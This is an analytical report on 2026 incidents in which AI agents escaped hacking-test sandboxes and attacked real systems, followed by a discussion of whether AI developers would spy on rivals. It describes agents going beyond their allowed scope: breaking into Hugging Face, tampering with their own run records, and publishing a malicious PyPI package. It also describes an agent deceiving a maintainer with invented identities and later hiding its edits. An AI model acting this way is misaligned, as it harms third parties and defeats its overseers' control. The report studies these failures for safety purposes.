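Some people see the incident as mainly an engineering failure. The software engineer Vivek Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that a model can act only through a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. OpenAI had deliberately made this harness permissive. Haldar thinks ordinary monitoring of the sandboxes' network traffic should have caught the agents. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs, and Haldar recommends another basic security practice to prevent this, which is to keep the records where the agents cannot change them.

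Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, also argues that the agents could improve their scores by undesirable means without anyone noticing, which shows that OpenAI's scoring and detection were inadequate but not that the agents had developed malicious intentions. She thinks that talking about the agents as if they were people protects OpenAI from scrutiny of its technical blunders and even wins it admiration. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise noted that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. In Common Dreams, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf said that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing or of the tools that developers give their models.

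One version of this view is that the agents did what OpenAI had asked. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the model had followed its goal in the cleverest way it could think of and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". That was a reasonable reading on 22 July, but it fits the later evidence less well. The instructions limited how the agents could reach the goal, and the agents understood this. Some also drifted away from the goal, including one that OpenAI quotes as writing, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

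Others see a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, accepts that this was a hacking test, that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, and that the sandbox may have been badly set up. He also agrees that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but replies that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". On this view, companies train models to succeed at difficult tasks, and the models learn to pursue success itself, including in ways nobody wanted. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, similarly says that a model will pursue its goal by any means available unless its developer explicitly trains it not to.

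The practical case for putting alignment first is that models keep improving. Cotra told Axios that focusing on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will look just as hard for security holes. The blogger thezvi agrees in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure won't be enough and that developers need to fix how they train models, but adds that nobody knows how yet.

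Both sides have a point. Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried or why so few stopped when they noticed that it was out of scope. OpenAI's failures were real. Its staff had seen warning signs in May and June, and it did not monitor the agents' chains of thought on these tests, as it did in much of its other work.

But OpenAI did try to repair the sandbox, and within two days the agents were online again through weaknesses that the software's maker didn't know about. Better monitoring might have caught them sooner, but they would still have been trying to get out. That favours Cotra's view, at least for agents as capable and persistent as these.

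OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned but describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The combination was not that rare at OpenAI, where agents had left each other notes and got around network restrictions during training in May. On 19 July a different research model took over part of OpenAI's own cloud using material earlier agents had left behind.

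### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment that bears directly on the dispute. It built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside systems while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the sparse instructions it normally gives research models with the setup its customers get, which has a production harness and a fuller system prompt (standing instructions that come before any task). The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the customer setup. OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's setup, but its technical report mentions ChatGPT in one place and its programming agent Codex in another. The report describes the experiments as preliminary.

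If the result holds up, it supports Haldar's view more than Cotra's, and would mean that much of what happened in July depended on things that are easy to change. One of them may be whether the model is told to stay within bounds, as Codex's system prompt does. Filters would spoil the measurement in a hacking test, but an instruction to keep off other people's systems might not.

The result does not show that the customer setup would have prevented the attack. OpenAI gives a ratio without the underlying rates, and its use of "can" suggests that the 100-fold figure is the best case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single one opened the way for hundreds of others, so even a hundredth of the original rate might have been enough to start the attack. OpenAI does not say which model it tested, or whether the test included a message board full of other agents urging the model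 on. It had taken the main model out of use by late July.

It also doesn't show that the models are better aligned. A system prompt changes what a model does while the prompt is there, but doesn't change what the model learned in training. Anyone who runs the model without the prompt, such as a researcher or a thief with a copy of the weights, could get the old behaviour back. Developers also do much of their training and testing without the customer setup, and this is where the agents learned to cheat and where they escaped.

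### Limits of the outside investigation

Nearly everything outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from METR and Redwood Research, which worked on OpenAI's terms. The original plan was two days on site, but OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice, for six days in all. They had roughly 285 transcripts at first, which OpenAI estimated covered about 30% of the activity in the attack. The set they received on the last visit covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

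OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI did ask for the investigation to consider whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. Outsiders have therefore examined the test's role in the attack, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the role of its training, which matters more for judging OpenAI's next model.

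OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought in the private version, and it cut some details of how it trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

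The most serious limit is that the investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't test whether the same model would still attack if its tasks were solvable or if it had no message board.

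## Other unintended intrusions and how often they happen

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and began contacting the affected organisations. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

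Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations, with four of the six involving the same organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months.

### A simulation with a live internet connection

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected. These exercises often include realistic-looking companies, so a model that came across a real one had some reason to think it was part of the test.

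Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a made-up company's chat application. It attacked the practice target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. In the most aggressive of its four runs, it downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users, collected chat histories and deleted an account. The model worked out that the company was real in every run, but never stopped for that reason.

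Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and wait for its practice target to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within about an hour of publication, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

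The third model was an internal research model. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took for other competitors' practice machines. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared that company out of scope and stopped.

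In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own practice target, which made the task impossible. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which rarely gave up, it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, read one person's personal information and carried on until its budget ran out.

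### Whether these cases differ from OpenAI's

In July Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's. It had found the incidents through its own review. Claude had used an open route to the internet, while OpenAI's agents had exploited a zero-day vulnerability. Anthropic's models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which the company considered more a failure of the test set-up than of alignment. And the newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

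The point about the open route is the best supported. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model went through its target machines, so the route wasn't always an ordinary internet connection. But none of the models needed a zero-day, and Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI, by contrast, did try to isolate its agents, but they broke out.

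Anthropic found the incidents itself, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed one. Unlike Hugging Face, the two victims Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic has largely withdrawn the claim about mistaken beliefs. By 31 August it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September it said it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

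It had changed its mind partly because of experiments. Researchers replayed the record of a run up to a chosen point, edited the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. If a false belief had caused Mythos 5's attack, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. Just before the model committed to its PyPI plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet made it drop the original route every time.

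Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was acting on a real system for only 1% of its actions.

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, which makes sense because the model already knew it was real. But a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. The model seems to have assumed it had permission without checking.

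The research model's decision to stop, the most encouraging fact in the July account, now looks partly like luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. But in another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Together with the January case, this suggests that giving models a working way to quit would prevent some intrusions.

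In July, Anthropic suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but tests of Mythos 5 make this doubtful. The model stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the scope immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule in the original instructions might have worked better than a reminder to a model that was already misbehaving, but these results don't show that it would have lasted through the incident's nearly 1,900 actions.

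The clearest remaining difference is that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together, while each Claude model acted alone, according to Anthropic. It said the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they had done. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one, whereas OpenAI had found that its own training rewarded shortcuts.

Outsiders have yet to confirm most of this. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. The agreement's first eight-week term would have ended by early November unless the two sides extended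 it. METR does not appear to have published its findings.

### The same model with the internet left on

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reason to doubt that Claude is consistently as open as it was in Anthropic's four cases. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. Between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

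In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

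The model that hid nothing in Anthropic's test was deceptive in a different test a few weeks or months later. The difference may be that the AISI agent's plan required persuading a person, and that person pushed back.

AISI found no resulting harm, and most of the 19 actions were unsuccessful intrusion attempts. It also found that in a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. Broken tasks don't fully explain the behavior, though, because in some runs agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

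### Irregular's other customers

Three more developers had incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI disclosed in early August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a made-up target. CyberScoop dates the incident to 29 July, two days after Anthropic warned Irregular about the problem, but that may only be when OpenAI learned of it.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. Calcalist identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says Meta first learned of the incident from Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full report.

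Google's cases were the last to become public. Willison quotes a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials found in a public code repository. Google said the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but saw no need to disclose them, because the model had done no harm and had stopped.

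Irregular's own account from August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, concentrates on one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company database. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name they believed was fictional, but it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model the practice target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model kept to those addresses. In "a handful of cases" it targeted the real domain.

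Irregular argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single scenario and "are not materially separate incidents". It also says that the real site was so poorly protected that the break-ins reveal little about any particular model. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Woodward is right, and Anthropic's account also contradicts the claim of a single scenario, since its three July incidents each involved a different scenario and the January one took place in yet another challenge.

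Irregular gave no total number of incidents. It said it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google did not comment until the following month.

| Model | Internet access | Target | Response to signs that the target was real | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Open by mistake | An unnamed third party | Hardly considered them | Anthropic |
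| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Company with a matching name | Accepted them and continued | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Security company, through PyPI | Explained them away | Anthropic |
| Anthropic research model | Open by mistake | Neighbours of the practice target | Explained them away, then stopped | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model | Open by mistake | Website with a matching name | Took it for the practice target | – |
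| Muse Spark 1.1 | Open by mistake | A third-party service | – | Irregular |
| Gemini | – | Three companies | Stopped | – |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Open on purpose | Open-source maintainers and others | Unclear | AISI |

### Attempts on Epoch AI

Such incidents continued after the summer's disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 that involved the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, and impersonated staff. They got no private data.

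Epoch AI's summary names Trajectory Labs but not the developer of the models, so the events can't be used to compare different developers' agents. They are relevant because the target works in AI and because they happened during an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. Taking more care only with hacking tests may therefore not be enough to prevent such intrusions.

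### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular says that incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations", an upper limit consistent with Anthropic's rate. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At Anthropic's rate, 5,000 simulations per release would produce about one affected run for every five releases.

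This figure is unreliable as a forecast. Four of the six runs hit the same company because of the same coincidence of names, so they are closer to one event than to four. Counting incidents instead gives three in 141,006, or about 21 per million. With so few incidents, the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 62 per million. It also assumes that the incidents were independent, which they weren't, because all three depended on the internet access that Irregular's environment wrongly provided.

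This dependence matters more than the small numbers. The chance of an accident like these is close to zero in a properly closed sandbox, but if the sandbox has a hole, every stuck agent that runs in it may find the same way out. A developer that ran a million tests would therefore be unlikely to see about 43 intrusions spread evenly among them, and might instead see none for a long time and then a cluster.

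The January incident brings the total to seven runs. Over the original 141,006 runs, that would be about 50 per million, though the true rate is a little lower because the missed batch of transcripts should be counted too. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, so the rate across that set is about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The larger set includes training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and logs from subordinate agents, many of which had little opportunity to break into anything.

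A more useful rate would count only runs in which an agent had a hacking task and a way onto the internet. AISI's test comes closest, with a rate of 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. AISI's overall rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. The two aren't strictly comparable, since AISI counted failed attempts and used only two challenges, but the counting alone can't explain a difference this large.

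Anthropic also built simulated exercises that the model could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of these, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Even so, the overall rate in Anthropic's review is probably low mainly because the dangerous conditions seldom occurred together, rather than because models behave well when they do.

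All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found or disclosed. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that "we don't really know the scale of the problem."

Outsiders have since found more cases. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a web security service. They found signs of agents getting around internet restrictions as early as 6 March, and three attempts to hack public data providers. They link at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. In *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, Nolan (2026) reported that the evidence also pointed to a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange in September,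 well after OpenAI had promised closer monitoring. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported two crude, failed attempts to hack US and Canadian government sites.

Other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public store of Ruby software, in May. They also found that agents had spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis while working on web research tasks. A count based only on hacking tests would miss the wiki activity. In an initial scan of its own evaluations in August, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them.

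These figures also don't measure how often one AI company's agents break into another's systems. Most of the known targets were ordinary businesses, public bodies and open-source projects, which agents reached because of a matching name, a neighbouring address or useful data. Hugging Face is the clearest case in which agents chose an AI company because of what it might hold, and one case is too few to calculate a rate.

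## Whether a developer would spy on a rival on purpose

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI developer sent agents into a rival's systems on purpose, so there isn't even a rough estimate of how often this happens. The evidence is indirect and comes from what companies stand to gain, what people have already taken from AI companies by other means, and what government spies have started doing with agents.

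### What a rival could gain, and for how long

A rival that stole a model's weights would get the result of a very expensive training run. It could run the model without filters, study it, or use it to produce unlimited training material for its own models. It would have trouble selling the stolen model under its own name, because the owner might recognise it, so most of the benefit would come from using it in-house. For a company close to the leading developers, that benefit would shrink quickly as newer models came out. Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and by September it was reporting results for Opus 5. A company two years behind would benefit more and for longer from the same theft.

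Training methods probably keep their value longer, since a company can apply them to later models. They include which data to use, how to score a model's work, and which expensive experiments failed. A thief would need the staff and computing power to use them, so they are worth most to a close competitor. An engineer can also write them down or remember them, and they tend to leak anyway as people change jobs.

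Unreleased results lose most of their value once the owner publishes them. Until then, just knowing that an approach works could save a rival months of trying others. Product plans are useful until the launch, which is often only weeks or months away.

These lifetimes are rough guesses, as nobody seems to have measured them. If they are about right, a company that wanted to keep up by spying would usually have to break in repeatedly, and each break-in would give the victim another chance to notice.

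### Secrets that employees carried out

In the best-known disputes over stolen AI secrets, the suspects were employees who already had access.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI. The evidence might point to theft by former employees, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) explained, but in that case xAI had sued the wrong party.

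xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate trade secrets. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, Lin ruled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The order does not let xAI amend its complaint again, and news coverage since then mentions no appeal. xAI also brought a separate case against a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

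Lin decided only that xAI's allegations were not enough to support a case against OpenAI, which doesn't establish that the former employees took nothing. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, notes that the court therefore never reached the harder problem of how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used any stolen secrets. A training method may leave no obvious trace in the finished model, so a company could have good reasons to suspect a rival and still be unable to prove anything.

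Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, went further. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own AI company. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. If the investors believed him, designs for computing systems may stay valuable longer than any single model.

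A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of the espionage charges, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and finding too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

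Ding is appealing against the rest, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his company, as well as the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it. Some coverage of the sanctions, including China Money Network's, still described him as convicted of espionage.

Both cases concern theft or alleged theft by people, and nobody claims that an agent was involved. Neither court found that an established AI company had ordered a theft. But Ding's conviction shows that someone who wanted to compete with Google was willing to steal from it and could do so with an ordinary staff login.

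### The distillation dispute

The largest dispute between AI companies over copying is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Lawfare reported that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

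On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale, to the use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and to its role as the "critical core" of the companies' work. They say distillation makes development times much shorter and lowers costs, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

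At least one detail in the advisory doesn't fit its timeline. The agencies say DeepSeek used a dozen US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The dozen include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for later versions, but the agencies don't explain the discrepancy.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published much more specific figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven Chinese companies, five of which are also on the agencies' list. The other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The figures cover different periods, so the daily averages below are more comparable than the totals.

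| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

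These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but Anthropic's bans had not stopped the practice. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and only it has the logs.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the accusations smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*,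 2026).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the US agencies say much the same. But its comparison with American companies is weak because, by its own account, China's open-source models are open to foreign firms, so an American company doesn't need a false identity to use one. The spokesperson did not respond to the allegations about evading restrictions.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and reported its findings in November, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, and that Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper but doesn't tell companies to distil American models in particular. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a 2024 paper how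 they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers published a paper in 2025 on using GPT-4 in a similar way. Because they published their methods openly, at least some of these researchers seem to have thought they were doing normal research rather than spying.

The two governments had discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering,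 algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### From false accounts to break-ins

A company that distils a rival's model sends it questions and gets answers, as a customer would. It doesn't get the weights, source code or internal documents. An intruder, by contrast, gets into systems that the owner hasn't opened to customers. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to AsiaOne, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

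Using a stolen access key to reach a rival's model comes close to an intrusion, because it means entering somebody else's account without permission. The key's owner is one of the victims. Anthropic says the Chinese companies generally reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and often use stolen keys that belong to legitimate businesses. But Anthropic attributes these practices to the proxy services, and a developer that buys access from one may not know, or may not ask, where it came from.

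The campaigns show that some developers will deceive a rival for months and carry on after getting caught. Alibaba used one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. According to the advisory, Moonshot AI used Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 to Fable 5, which also fits the idea that what a company copies soon goes out of date.

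Distillation attempts don't show that the same developers would break into a rival's systems. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and switched to models whose safeguards its employees thought were weaker. A company that does this is looking for an easy source, and breaking into a rival's network is hard. Anthropic also saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic was looking for misuse of its services and might not have seen an attempt to steal the models themselves.

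Distillation may reduce the temptation to break in, because it provides part of what a thief would want at much lower risk. If so, better defences against copying a rival's answers could give a company more reason to consider stealing the model. There is no evidence that this has happened.

### Agents already work for state spies

Governments already use AI agents for espionage, whether or not AI companies would. The best-known case is the September 2025 attack through Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got into a small number of its roughly thirty targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented credentials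 or reported public information as a secret it had extracted.

Several experts doubted the headline figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the case looked like "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the important decisions and corrected the AI's errors. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many parts of the story were plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial and was more worried that the AI had largely coordinated them on its own.

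Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and supporter of open models, was harsher, saying that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. An error about the AI's speed didn't help Anthropic's credibility. Anthropic first claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

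The critics are probably right about the percentage, since a share like 80–90% depends heavily on what one counts. An AI can carry out nearly all the commands in an attack while people make nearly all the important decisions. But people picked the targets and an agent did at least a large part of the work of getting in, so the dispute has little bearing on whether agents can be used for deliberate spying. Anthropic did not name the large technology companies among the targets, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them develops AI.

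A later case comes closer to industrial espionage. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described an operation whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Using AI for much of the work, the attackers stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out the product's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. A company spying on a rival AI developer would want similar information.

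These cases show that deliberate espionage with agents is practical. They are weak evidence about whether an AI company would do it, because state intelligence services were already breaking into networks and have no customers or shareholders to lose.

### Reasons a developer would hold back

The best-supported reason to doubt that a developer would spy on a rival on purpose is that companies have cheaper and safer ways to learn about each other. They can hire a rival's staff, and Lin's June ruling leaves a new employer considerable room to ask about past work. They can also distil a rival's model by training their own on its outputs. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected.

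A developer can even learn about its rivals from its own logs. While investigating abuse of its service, Anthropic discovered that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. One set of requests contained the specifications and strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. However, none of these routes provides a rival's weights, which are the most valuable target, so the argument is weakest there.

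Developers have some reason to fear prosecution. Ding's theft conviction still stands, and the sanctions covered an investment firm as well as his own company. But the case was against one employee, and xAI's suit shows how hard it can be to connect a theft to a rival company. Chinese companies also have less to fear from American courts. Lawfare's writers doubted that a US plan to act against distillation would worry Chinese labs much.

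Another reason is that staff might go to the press, including those who set up the agents and those who use what the agents steal. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, according to WDBO, a US radio station. That is only slight evidence, since objecting to a company's general direction is different from exposing a secret crime. There is also evidence that staff might stay quiet. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the public heard about none of them until after the attack on Hugging Face. People may not speak up about something that looks like routine engineering trouble.

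Concern about investors might deter a developer from spying too. WDBO also reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a company planning such a sale would have a lot to lose from a spying scandal. There is no direct evidence that this concern has kept any AI company from spying.

### Reasons it might not

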